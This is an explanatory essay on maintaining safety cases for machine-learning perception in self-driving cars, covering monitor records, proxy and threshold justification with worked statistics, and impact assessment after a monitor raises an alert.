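A planned response needs a deadline because, according to the survey, detecting an anomaly doesn't help if people respond when it is too late to intervene safely. It also needs someone responsible for it. For a self-driving car, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect that fleet owners, independent servicing centres, manufacturers and private owners may all be involved in collecting the data, possibly across national borders. If the record doesn't name one of them as responsible, each may assume that another is dealing with the alert.

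Ownership includes the right to change the record. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) compares several established formats for recording decisions and finds that none has a place for the authority that settled the matter, what the resulting status does not establish, or a way to challenge it. All three omissions would matter here. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy accept that an assessment may find a trigger was defined incorrectly by the engineers. An assessor who finds this needs to know who can approve a new trigger. Otherwise she has to keep a bad threshold or change it on her own authority.

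The version fields connect the alert to the system that produced it. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires teams to associate indicator data with the configuration item it came from, and to consider updating the indicators when they analyse the safety impact of a software update. If a record omits the version, its rationale may refer to a model that no longer exists. A review date helps catch outdated rationales even when nothing obvious has changed. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect regular reviews to cover even criteria that have never triggered, and they cite new monitoring technology and new legal requirements as reasons to improve the monitors.

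### Missed pedestrian detections: an adequate and a poor entry

For the missed-detection monitor, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy supply the claim, the unit of measurement, the trigger and the reasoning behind the 10%. The other entries in the example are illustrative, including the counting method and every rate, date and version number. Suppose the detector missed 2.0 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing and safety requirement SR1 allows up to 3.0. The trigger is then 2.2, which is 10% above the test rate.

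| Field | Adequate entry | Poor entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent claim | G2.1, that the implementation of the object detection component addresses SR1 (safety case issue 5). The challenge claim is CC1. | Pedestrian safety |
| Consequence of failure | The car may brake late, or not at all, for a person in its path. | System may be unsafe |
| Measurement | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet, calculated weekly from vehicle logs. A person counts as one miss if the detector first draws a box around them at less than 50 metres. | Missed detections |
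| Reason for the choice | It is the closest available measure of the performance that SR1 concerns. Rejected: collisions, emergency stops, the model's confidence score. | Key safety metric |
| Gap between proxy and target | The count omits anyone the detector never boxes. It includes people who step out from behind an obstacle. It also rises when cars meet more people per mile. | None |
| Trigger | The rate exceeds the rate in the test results by 10%. | 10% above baseline |
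| Origin of the threshold | The test rate is 2.0, recounted from the test recordings by the fleet method. Testing comfortably exceeded SR1, so small deviations need no response. A trigger at 2.2 leaves a margin before 3.0. | Engineering judgement |
| Meaning of a trigger | The detector is doing worse on the road than in testing. SR1 may still hold. | Safety threshold breached |
| Known monitor failures | Cars without a network connection report late. A dirty lens can hide people from both the detector and the count. Reviewers check a sample of video each month. | None |
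| Planned response | Within one working day, check the software version, camera changes and operating conditions. Within five, complete an impact assessment. Above 3.0, restrict the affected cars at once. | Investigate |
| Owner | The fleet safety manager responds to the alert. The safety case manager approves any change to the trigger. | J. Smith |
| Model and data versions | Detector 4.2, training data 7, test data 3, camera type B. Calculate the rate separately for each detector version. | Current release |
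| Review date and history | 1 March 2027, and whenever the detector, camera or operating area changes. This is issue 2; issue 1 is in the archive. | Annual |

The poor entry has no empty boxes, so a manager checking for blanks would accept it. But "J. Smith" may have left the company, and "current release" stopped identifying the right model when the team released another one.

The word "baseline" is more dangerous because it looks precise. An analyst could reasonably take it to mean the previous quarter's rate. If the true rate then rises by 5% every quarter, no quarter is ever 10% above the one before, and the monitor stays silent. After nine quarters the rate is

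2.0 × 1.05⁹ ≈ 3.1 misses per 1,000 miles,

which is above the limit in SR1. Measured against the fixed test rate, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy intended, the same rise would pass 2.2 after two quarters. (Whether a fleet can tell a 10% rise from chance depends on how far it drives.)

The two entries also lead to different readings of an alert at 2.3. With "Safety threshold breached", an engineer might take the whole fleet off the road, or she might notice that nobody has been hurt and close the alert. With the adequate entry, she can see that the rate is still below 3.0, so challenge claim CC1, that performance in operation does not satisfy SR1, is not yet true on this measure. The alert is evidence against the assumption that the test results predict performance on the road. That weakens the testing branch of the argument, and she has some time to find out why the results differ before SR1 itself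 fails.

Calculating the rate separately for each detector version can reveal a problem that the fleet average hides. Suppose half the fleet's miles come from cars with detector version 4.2, which misses 1.9 pedestrians per 1,000 miles, and half from cars with version 4.3, which misses 2.4. The average is 2.15, just under the trigger, even though the new version's rate is 20% above the test rate.

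The gap field needs the most thought. The fleet has no list of the pedestrians who were there, so this monitor infers misses from late boxes. If the detector first identifies someone at 30 metres, it probably should have done so at 50. Suppose an update leaves the detector unable to recognise people under umbrellas at any distance. Before the update, it boxed many of them late, and each one counted as a miss. Now it never boxes them, so they disappear from the count and the miss rate improves. An assessor who has read the gap field will know that the count can fall because the detector has got worse, and that the monthly video check may show this.

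The same field records why the team recounted the test results. People had labelled every pedestrian in the test images, so the original test rate included pedestrians the detector missed entirely. The road figure counted only late boxes, so comparing the two would have made the fleet look better than it was.

### Why list the variables that the team rejected?

The reason for choosing a variable should include the alternatives and why the team rejected them. In the pedestrian example, the team might have rejected collisions because they are rare and come too late, emergency stops because they have many other causes, and the model's confidence score because a model can be confident and wrong. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) similarly distinguishes leading metrics, such as failed pedestrian detections on a single sensor channel, from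 lagging ones, such as collisions in real-world operation. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone, so a team that had chosen collisions would also have needed a leading indicator.

A list of rejected variables, with the reasons for rejecting them, is useful partly because those reasons can stop applying. A team may decide against comparing the camera with a second sensor because its cars don't have one that can identify pedestrians independently. If next year's model does, the comparison could become the best monitor, since it could detect pedestrians the camera missed. At the next review, an engineer can check which reasons on the list still apply. Without the list, she would have to think of the comparison again, and she might assume that her predecessors had rejected it for a reason that still applied.

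Rejected variables can also help in an investigation. Emergency stops are a poor trigger for this claim, but once the missed-detection rate has risen, an assessor may want to know whether cars are also braking hard more often in the same places. Listing emergency stops in the record will remind her that the data exist.

Sometimes the team rejects every candidate, which leaves the claim without a monitor. A reviewer who sees only a list of monitors can't tell whether the engineers overlooked the claim or tried and failed to find something measurable. Adding a monitor would correct an oversight, but a claim that nobody can monitor may need more evidence before deployment or a wider safety margin.

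There are precedents for keeping this material. *Record Sufficiency* describes issue-based information systems, a format devised for planning and policy deliberation, in which people record each position on an issue with the arguments for and against it. It also describes architecture decision records, short documents in which software teams note the context, status and consequences of each significant decision. Teams keep superseded records instead of deleting them. A monitor record needs only one line for each rejected variable that somebody seriously proposed, giving the reason for rejecting it and the change that would justify reconsidering it.

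### How much detail is enough?

Records take time to write and maintain, and people stop reading long ones. Falessi, Briand and colleagues (2013), in *The value of design rationale information*, tested whether software engineers could document less. In two controlled experiments with 75 master's students, they found that the value of an item depended on the kind of information and the activity it supported. Keeping only the items that participants required at least half the time cut the documentation to about half its size.

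The first finding supports a short record. A monitor record mainly has to help people assess alerts, so it can omit material that would help only with other tasks, such as redesigning the camera mount. The half-the-time rule is less suitable because the experiments concerned software design decisions, and because the rule depends on how often people need an item, which can be a poor guide to its importance in safety work.

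A rule that keeps only fields needed at least half the time would remove the field for known monitor failures, even though this field can save more time than it takes to write. Suppose an assessor needs it for one alert in ten, and without it takes three working days, or 24 hours, to rediscover the problem. Omitting the field then adds an average of 2.4 hours per alert, while writing it takes perhaps 20 minutes, once. This calculation leaves out any harm that occurs during those three days.

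A team short of time should first write down what no one could recover later, especially the reasons for its decisions, even if other fields are easier to fill in. An engineer can find the monitor's update rate in the software and the test rate in the test report, but she can't learn from either why her predecessors rejected emergency stops or that they knew the count omitted some pedestrians. The record should link to the information that exists elsewhere, which also avoids having to keep a second copy of the test results up to date.

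Some records can be very short. The software version monitor measures its target almost directly, so its gap field may need only one sentence about cars that fail to report their version. The missed-detection monitor needs a longer record because its proxy is indirect and its threshold involves a judgement about margin. The adequate entry above takes up about a page, and even if all nine items in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's list needed that much, the set would be shorter than many test reports.

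A system with hundreds of monitors needs a way to avoid repetition in its records. BP uses rule sets, which are default entries for a specified alarm condition, so that engineers don't have to write every gas detector's record from scratch. Defaults could also work for the calibration of eight identical cameras on a car. They suit the measurement and the known failures, because these depend on the device. They are riskier for the dependent claim and the consequence, because the front camera may support the claim about pedestrians while the rear one supports only a claim about parking.

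Teams can also compare templates by trying them out. *One Size Fits All* (2026) compares widely used templates for architecture decision records on comprehension, usability and ease of adoption, with the aim of balancing the effort of writing records against their value to readers. A small trial would test comprehension of monitor records. The team gives a record and an invented alert to an engineer who did not work on the system, and asks her which claim is in doubt, what she would check first and how long she has to respond. If she has to ask what "baseline" means, the entry should define it.

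## How are a proxy and a threshold justified?

During testing, an engineer can count a detector's errors because someone has labelled every pedestrian in the images. On the road, these correct answers, called the ground truth, are usually missing, so she has to monitor a proxy and set a threshold for how far it may move before someone must respond. She has to explain why the proxy would change if the claim in the safety case became false. She also has to explain how the threshold distinguishes a real change from chance, and whether an alert would come early enough to be useful.

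### Four proxies and what they assume

Picardi and colleagues suggest using other sensors, context and basic facts about the world to make up for the missing ground truth. The table gives four of their examples. The last two columns, which are inferred from the examples, list an assumption that each one adds and an error that it would miss.

| Proxy | What it stands in for | What it assumes | An error it would miss |
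|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the channels of a drone's camera | Correct outputs from each channel's model | The channels are rarely wrong together | A new crop disease that misleads every channel |
| A moisture sensor | A road-sign classifier's accuracy in fog | Moisture readings follow the fog in front of the camera | Glare from a low sun on a dry day |
| Continuous movement of a detected pedestrian | Correct boxes around pedestrians | A real person stays visible from frame to frame | A person the detector never finds |
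| The car's position on a map | False readings of speed-limit signs | The map is current and nobody has put up a temporary sign | A real sign that the classifier fails to read |

The drone has a six-channel camera for monitoring crops, and a separate model may analyse each channel. All six channels record the same objects, so their outputs should be related. In the example, when channels 1, 3 and 4 predict a certain outcome, channel 2 agrees with probability 0.98. The engineers should expect about 20 disagreements in 1,000 such cases and respond only to a change in the rate. If the number rises to 60, something has probably changed, although the count doesn't show which channel is faulty. All the channels may still be wrong even if the number stays at 20.

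During development, engineers measure the classifier's accuracy at different fog densities. In operation, they use the moisture sensor's reading to look up the accuracy they should expect. This works only if the fog in their tests resembled real fog.

The pedestrian check relies on the physical fact that a person can't vanish or jump across the scene, so a box that does so indicates a fault somewhere in the sensing. Picardi and colleagues suggest that such checks could provide estimates of false positives and even of mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. Estimating mean average precision seems much harder, because it also depends on missed pedestrians, and if the detector never finds someone, there is no box for the check to follow.

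In the map example, a car on a British motorway reports a 30 mph sign. Picardi and colleagues treat the report as a false positive because such a sign is unlikely there. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the classifier makes the mistake, so a proxy that was adequate for one version of a model can mislead engineers about the next. Suppose that over a million motorway miles a fleet passes 10 real 30 mph signs, perhaps at roadworks, and the classifier reports all of them plus 200 that don't exist. About 95% of the reports are false, so counting them all as errors makes the error count only slightly too high. If a better classifier reports the 10 real signs and only 10 that don't exist, half the reports are true, and the monitor counts twice as many errors as the classifier made.

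A team can test these assumptions by hand-labelling a sample of operational data and comparing the proxy with the true errors in the sample. The result is the best justification a rationale can give for a proxy.

### A monitor trained on degraded images

A moisture sensor detects only one cause of poor accuracy. On the road, fog, spray and a greasy lens may all affect the same image. Vardal and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate, from the image itself, how much the combined effect is likely to reduce the first model's accuracy. The second model doesn't have to identify the cause.

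They tried this with a classifier for German speed-limit signs that had an accuracy of 0.98 on clean images. To imitate bad conditions, they added haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel with a fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour.

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 the fog hides it completely. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The study used five levels each of fog and blur, after lowering the strongest levels to keep the images realistic. Applying all 25 combinations to 4,110 images produced 102,750 images.

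Next, they measured the classifier's accuracy under each combination and divided the combinations into three bands.

| Accuracy of the sign classifier | Combinations of haze and blur | What the car would do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Limit its top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Hand over to a person or stop |

Finally, they trained a neural network to place images in the correct band, and it did so for 92% of the test images. Always choosing the top band would have scored 60%, since 15 of the 25 combinations belong there.

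This early result is promising, but it is weak evidence of how the network would perform in real weather. Vardal and colleagues describe it as a simple demonstration. They spread the haze and blur evenly over each image, and they acknowledge that real conditions are more complex. They also shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test data, so nearly every sign in the test data probably also appeared in the training data at another level of haze or blur. The 92% measures how well the network recognises the kinds of degradation it was trained on, and the network could perform much worse in sleet.

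The bands also need a justification. In the proposed method, engineers derive them from a safety analysis of how the classifier's performance affects the vehicle, but Vardal and colleagues assumed 70% and 40% for the demonstration. A car in the top band might misread almost three signs in ten and carry on as normal, and someone would have to justify allowing that. They warn that different bands could make the monitor miss more high-risk outputs, or give so many false warnings that people ignore it or turn it off. As one solution, they suggest waiting for several high-risk images before giving a warning. This would filter out isolated mistakes, but an unfamiliar kind of haze might cause the monitor to make mistakes in every frame.

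### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Vardal and colleagues sorted their images by the classifier's accuracy. Many other monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, on the assumption that a model is reliable only on inputs similar to that data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target. They distinguish these out-of-distribution inputs from out-of-model-scope inputs, which the model gets wrong. The two groups would be identical only if a model were right on every input similar to its training data and wrong on every other input.

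Their example is an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.937 on ordinary test images. Its accuracy fell to 0.804 when they brightened the images by a factor of 2, and to 0.379 at a factor of 4. This scale has no obvious point at which an image becomes out-of-distribution.

Suppose a monitor can identify every image brightened by a factor of 2, and the system receives 1,000 of these and 1,000 ordinary images. The monitor rejects all the brightened images, including 804 that the classifier gets right, and accepts all the ordinary ones, including 63 that the classifier gets wrong. It therefore detects unfamiliar images perfectly but catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, and about four in five of its rejections are unnecessary.

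Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors like this in 54 scenarios, which included unknown objects, altered images and deliberate attacks. The median share of errors caught was below 93% even for unknown objects, which should have been the easiest case because the classifier has no correct label for them and is always wrong. The detectors missed the errors that the classifier made on familiar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds for neural network monitors, likewise considers a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

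This standard is right for a claim about performance but not for every claim in a safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list images outside the test distribution as one trigger. Such images threaten the claim that the test cases are sufficient for the car's operating context. They are evidence against this claim even if the car's detector handles them correctly, just as a child's voice is outside the evidence for a speech model tested on adults. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images can therefore check the sufficiency claim fairly directly but be a poor proxy for a claim about performance. Readers need to know which claim the monitor is for before they can judge the choice of proxy.

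A monitor also needs a threshold. *Monitizer* (2024), a paper on automating the design of such monitors, explains that they typically compute a value from the input and the network's behaviour and compare it with a threshold. Many also have other parameters to tune. Guérin and colleagues set the threshold for most of the monitors they compared at the value that best balanced catching errors against keeping correct answers. They left open how a team should choose a threshold in practice.

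### Can a fleet detect a 10% rise in missed pedestrians?

The missed-detection trigger looks simpler because it compares a count with a number from a test report. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set it at 10% above the test rate and count misses over a set period of 1,000 miles. They describe their examples as simplified, so their table is only an illustration, but taking it literally still helps show what a real threshold would need.

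Assume again a test rate of 2.0, so the trigger is any rate above 2.2. A car can't miss a fraction of a pedestrian, so a single period of 1,000 miles needs 3 misses to raise an alert. The Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, gives the probability of this happening by chance. If the detector has not changed,

P(3 or more misses) = 1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2) ≈ 0.32.

If the true rate has risen to 2.2,

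P(3 or more misses) = 1 − e⁻²·²(1 + 2.2 + 2.42) ≈ 0.38.

The monitor would raise an alert in 32% of periods when nothing was wrong, and in 38% when the detector was 10% worse. A fleet of 500 cars that each drive 40 miles a day covers 20 such periods daily. Its operators would receive six or seven false alarms a day, and about one more alert a day if the detector were 10% worse.

They need a longer period. Suppose they will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 2.2. Over n thousand miles, an unchanged detector misses 2.0n pedestrians on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(2.0n). For large counts, the total exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations about 5% of the time, and falls more than 1.282 below it about 10% of the time. The trigger must therefore satisfy two conditions:

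trigger = 2.0n + 1.645√(2.0n)

trigger = 2.2n − 1.282√(2.2n)

Setting them equal gives

√n = (1.645√2.0 + 1.282√2.2) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 21.1,

so n is about 447. The fleet has to drive 447,000 miles, which takes about 22 days. The same calculation for larger changes gives much shorter periods.

| True rate to detect | Miles needed | Time for 500 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (10% higher) | 447,000 | 22 days |
| 2.4 (20% higher) | 116,000 | 6 days |
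| 3.0 (50% higher) | 21,000 | 1 day |

In the earlier example, safety requirement SR1 allowed a maximum of 3.0. The fleet can detect a rise to that level in about a day, so a team could reasonably use one trigger for a breach of SR1 and a slower one for small changes.

Over 447,000 miles, the trigger is about 943 misses, or 2.11 per 1,000 miles. If the team leaves the trigger at 2.2, it will detect a true rate of 2.2 only about half the time, however far the fleet drives, because the observed rate is about as likely to fall below 2.2 as above it. The team has to record whether "10%" means the rise it wants to detect or the point at which the alert goes off.

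These mileages are probably too low. Misses tend to come in clusters, for example when a crowd leaves a stadium in the rain, and this makes the count vary more than it would under a Poisson model. If the variance is twice the average, the fleet must drive twice as far. The test rate is also an estimate. If it came from 200 misses in 100,000 miles, the true rate during testing could plausibly have been from 1.7 to 2.3 per 1,000 miles, and driving after deployment doesn't make that estimate more precise. If the tests and the fleet cover equal distances, each must cover about 875,000 miles to achieve the same error rates.

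The mix of conditions can also move the rate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a model's error by weighting each possible input by its probability in use, which engineers call the operational profile. Suppose the detector misses 1.5 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in dry weather and 4.0 in rain. If 20% of the test miles were wet, the test rate was

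0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 2.0.

If 28% of the fleet's miles are wet, the rate is

0.72 × 1.5 + 0.28 × 4.0 ≈ 2.2.

A rainy autumn would be enough to reach the trigger level, even if the detector had not changed. The risk would still have gone up, but separate rates for wet and dry roads would make the cause much easier to find.

### Checking more than once

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single check, and most teams will check repeatedly. If the fleet's operators calculate the rate every week, they have 140,000 miles of data each time and expect 280 misses. With the trigger at 2.2, an unchanged detector will set off an alert in just under 5% of weeks. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

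1 − 0.954⁵² ≈ 0.91.

If a team tests a running total instead of separate weeks, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly because the totals overlap. But a team that keeps testing at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm over all the checks together. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a series of bets against the claim. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each observation it multiplies the score by a factor that averages no more than 1 if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% limit, the alarm level is 1/0.05 = 20, and the team can look at the score as often as it likes.

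Cao and colleagues apply this to a different problem, but it also works for missed pedestrians. After n thousand miles and k misses, the factor could be

e^(−0.2n) × 1.1^k,

which averages exactly 1 if the true rate is 2.0. A week with the expected 280 misses reduces the score to 0.27 of its previous value. A week with 308 misses, a rate of 2.2, multiplies it by 3.9. Starting from 1, three such weeks in a row take the score to about 58, well past the alarm level.

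This flexibility means that a reliable alarm takes more miles. If the true rate is 2.2 from the start, the fleet needs roughly 620,000 miles for a 90% chance of an alarm, compared with 447,000 for the single check, although the alarm comes after about 310,000 miles on average. A bigger problem is that the score shrinks while the detector is working well. After one good year, it would be so small that a new 10% rise might take another year to raise an alarm.

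Cao and colleagues reduce this problem with a rule that stops betting while recent evidence favours the claim. They also restart the score for each episode of operation, so their guarantee covers one episode at a time. Extending it to several episodes requires dividing the permitted 5% between them. Dividing it equally between 52 weekly scores raises the alarm level from 20 to 1,040, which makes small changes harder to detect.

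Their own experiments concern barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the number never rises on average from one step to the next, its starting value limits the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. Engineers who learn such a function from data can't be sure that this condition will hold in use, so the monitor bets that the number will rise. In one system with a valid certificate and a 5% limit, the alarm rate was 0.9% for the worst of 1,000 starting states. In two systems with invalid certificates, the rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states.

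They also introduced faults into the control of a robot arm. In 180 faulty runs, the arm left its safe area 83 times without the monitor and 19 times when an alarm triggered a protective stop. In some runs it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. This happened even though the alarm level was set lower at the start of each run to give faster warnings, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The paper also proves that no preset schedule of alarm levels that goes below 1/α can guarantee the original limit. Failures this fast need a direct safety check, such as the rule that makes a robot brake when it moves too quickly near a person.

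### Comparing safety gained with availability lost

Detection and false-alarm rates count every error equally, although missing a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less dangerous than missing one in the road. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), from the same Toulouse group, propose three measures that can account for this difference. They give each outcome a safety score and a mission score, then compare the averages.

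- Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
- Residual hazard is the average safety score with a perfect model minus the average with the real model and its monitor.
- Availability cost is the average mission score without the monitor minus the average with it.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and the monitor rejects 80 of the wrong predictions and 70 of the correct ones. The safety score is 0 for a wrong prediction that gets through and 1 otherwise. The mission score is 0 for a correct prediction that the monitor rejects and 1 otherwise. The average safety score is 0.90 without the monitor and 0.98 with it, so the safety gain is 0.08 and the residual hazard is 0.02. The average mission score falls from 1 to 0.93 with the monitor, so the availability cost is 0.07.

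A stricter threshold might reject 95 of the wrong predictions and 300 of the right ones. That would stop 15 more errors but also reject 230 more correct predictions, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. For example, the 80 errors caught at the original threshold might all involve pedestrians on the pavement and would each have reduced the safety score by only 0.1, while the 20 that got through involve people in the road and each reduce it by 1.

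| Case | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, all errors equal | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| Stricter threshold, all errors equal | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.300 |
| Original threshold, errors weighted by harm | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.070 |

The monitor still catches 80% of the errors, but it now removes only 0.008 of the original 0.028 of hazard, or 29%.

The choice of scores made a large difference in one of the paper's experiments. In a simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or the detector's boxes were inconsistent. Guerin and colleagues scored the monitor in two ways over 53 runs with different faults. When they scored it on whether it detected the model's errors, the safety gain was 0.187, the residual hazard 0.060 and the availability cost 0.065. When they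 scored it on accidents, the safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075, so the monitor prevented half of the accidents, and the availability cost was 0.80.

Part of that 0.80 arises because an emergency stop ended the simulated run, so an early false alarm lost all the remaining driving time, whereas a real car could set off again. Even so, a team that had seen only the first set of results would have expected the monitor to be effective with little loss of driving time.

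False alarms can also reduce safety. In another of the paper's examples, a drone has to make an emergency landing and the monitor rejects sites that look dangerous. If the monitor rejects a good site and no other is available, the drone comes down by parachute wherever it is, and the safety gain can be negative. A false alarm that makes a car hand control to an inattentive driver could also reduce safety.

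### What an assessor needs to know about a threshold

"10% above the test rate" is too little for an assessor to work with when an alert arrives. She should be able to repeat the calculation behind the threshold. For the missed-detection monitor, the entry could give these facts, with illustrative values:

- Purpose: to detect a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 misses per 1,000 miles. The alert goes off at 2.11, calculated over 875,000 miles, or about 44 days.
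- Baseline: 1,750 misses in 875,000 test miles, 20% of them in rain.
- Error rates: a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and a 90% chance of detecting a rate of 2.2, if misses are independent.
- Number of checks: about eight a year, each with its own 5%.
- Margin: SR1 allows 3.0. A separate trigger should detect a rise to that level in about a day.
- Cost of waiting: at a rate of 2.2, the fleet misses 175 more pedestrians in each 44-day period than it would at 2.0.
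- Check on the proxy: in the latest hand-labelled sample, the automatic count included 41 of 50 missed pedestrians.

The team may reconsider the threshold before deployment because waiting leads to additional misses. If 175 more misses are unacceptable, the team can accept more false alarms to shorten the wait, or restrict where the cars drive until it has more data.

The entry should also identify the data the team used to choose the threshold. If the team tried twenty thresholds on one set of labelled images and kept the best, its error rates on those images are probably lower than they would be on new images. An assessor who knows this can check the threshold on fresh data before deciding how much weight to give the alert.

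## What happens to the model and the safety case when a monitor fires?

An automatic response, such as the car handing control to its driver when the light fades, deals only with the immediate danger. Over the following days, someone may also have to carry out an impact assessment to decide whether the alert changes what the developers can claim about the system.

A handover at dusk rarely needs one, because the engineers expected nightfall and designed for it. Frequent handovers at noon are more likely to need one, because they may come from a failing light sensor or a new route with long tunnels. The safety case may also not cover how well a driver copes with ten handovers in an hour.

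Some monitors have no automatic response. A single car can't react to the fleet's missed-detection rate, or to a report that a garage has fitted a different camera. The people who receive these alerts have to arrange any immediate protection, often before they know the cause. Under the planned response in the missed-detections record, they impose an immediate restriction only if the rate exceeds 3.0 misses per 1,000 miles.

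### From the alert to the affected claims

In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach, an impact assessment starts when a trigger fires or when a planned review raises concern about one. The assessor should first confirm that the reported change is real by checking the monitor's known failures and recalculating the figure from the logs. Even a real change in a device's output values may not originate in its algorithm, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report* (2025), which describes a workshop on monitoring medical AI. For instance, the same model may start to flag more scans after a hospital replaces a scanner.

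Next, she reads the monitor record to find the dependent claim and what the engineers thought a trigger would mean. Jaradat, Punnekkat and Bate observe that changes often happen years after deployment, when it is harder to know which parts of the argument they affect. By then, she may have no one to ask. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would go beyond the recorded claim to review every branch of the safety case that refers to the trigger, and look further if the alert reveals a new hazard.

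Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give rules for following the damage through a GSN diagram:

- Doubt about a claim, strategy or piece of evidence spreads up to the claims that rely on it, down to the elements that support it, and sideways to its context.
- Doubt about a context, assumption or justification spreads to the claim that cites it and to everything beneath that claim, because the lower elements inherit the context.

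A false assumption can therefore affect far more of the diagram than a faulty test report can. The daylight assumption applies to the whole detector, so a trip in the dark puts every claim about the detector in doubt for that trip.

These rules identify only potential damage, so an engineer still has to judge whether each element is affected. When she considers an element unaffected, Kelly and McDermid recommend that she note the reason on the diagram. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether she assessed the element or overlooked it. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, reports that existing methods mark more elements as affected than really are, so she will probably have many such notes to write.

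A flaw in one piece of evidence can weaken a safety case without defeating its main claim. In one of Kelly and McDermid's examples, the safety case for a nuclear reactor's control system claims that the system responds in under 5 seconds. Code analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. They can no longer rely on the 2.7-second figure, but the tests still support the main claim with plenty of margin. The team can accept a weaker argument for a while, or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool and restate the lower-level claim if the result changes.

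A second line of argument may give an ML component less protection. The argument for the pedestrian detector has a testing branch and a development branch, but if the test images omit some kind of street, the training images probably do too, and both branches would then fail for the same reason.

The assessor can now judge the effect on the model. She may find that the model performs as well as before and only the safety case is out of date, as happened when encounters with one class of object doubled.

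### Six possible effects of the missed-detections trigger

Suppose a monitor fires because the fleet of 500 cars has missed 2.3 pedestrians per 1,000 miles over 875,000 miles, compared with 2.0 in testing. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list six possible impacts of such an alert, and more than one may apply. The checks in the table are suggestions.

| Possible impact | What the assessor could check |
|---|---|
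| The claims below G2.1 are in doubt | Whether the test and development evidence still describes these cars |
| The cars operate in conditions the developers didn't expect | Weather, lighting and streets, compared with the test data |
| The risk of hitting a pedestrian is higher than estimated | Each subsystem that contributes to a detection |
| The engineers defined the trigger incorrectly | The baseline and the counting method |
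| Claims above G2.1 are in doubt | How those claims use SR1, and with what margin |
| The problem affects all or only part of the fleet | Separate rates for each region, software version and camera type |

It makes sense to start with the last row, because dividing the data is cheap and the result can change every other answer. Suppose that 400 of the cars still miss 2.0 pedestrians per 1,000 miles, while the 100 cars in one hilly city miss 3.5. The fleet's rate is then

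0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.3.

SR1 allows 3.0, so the fleet as a whole appears to meet it, but the cars in the hilly city don't. The team should restrict those 100 cars immediately, even though the fleet-wide figure called only for an investigation. (If she divides a fleet in enough ways, some group will look bad by chance. But these cars drove 175,000 miles and missed about 612 people where she would have expected 350, which is far too large a difference for that.)

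The location may explain why the monitor fired, because people ahead of the car appear higher or lower in the image on steep streets than on flat roads. If the test data contained few such images, claim G2.1.1.2, that the test cases were sufficient for the operating context, is in doubt, though the test results remain accurate for the streets they covered. The claim that the model meets its requirements in the defined environment is also in doubt, because the training data probably has the same gap. If the monitor for operating conditions raised no alert, it may not measure slope, so it should be revised too.

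The assessor still has to check the other subsystems, because the hills may be a coincidence. For example, one garage might service every car in the city and align the cameras badly.

She also has to check the part of the safety case above G2.1, which may combine missed detections with other causes to estimate the risk of a collision. A calculation that used SR1's limit of 3.0 would still hold after a general rise to 2.3, but one that used the test rate of 2.0 would need revision. Neither calculation would cover a city with a rate of 3.5.

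Suppose instead that the rate is 2.3 everywhere. The trigger may be wrong, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy describe as essentially a false positive. For example, the engineers may have measured the baseline on quiet suburban roads, while the fleet meets 15% more pedestrians per mile. A detector that is no worse, and misses the same proportion of them, would then produce a rate of 2.0 × 1.15 = 2.3. The baseline needs correcting, but the assessor can't dismiss the increase in risk, because the cars are missing 15% more people per mile. In the example record, the safety case manager has to approve any new trigger, so the person who closes the alert can't also change the limit.

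### A drifting camera

When missed detections are the trigger, the assessor starts from a high-level claim and has to search for a cause. With camera drift, she already knows the cause and has to find everything it affects. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy point out that this could include any subsystem that uses the camera, and that the relevant claims may be in different branches of the safety case.

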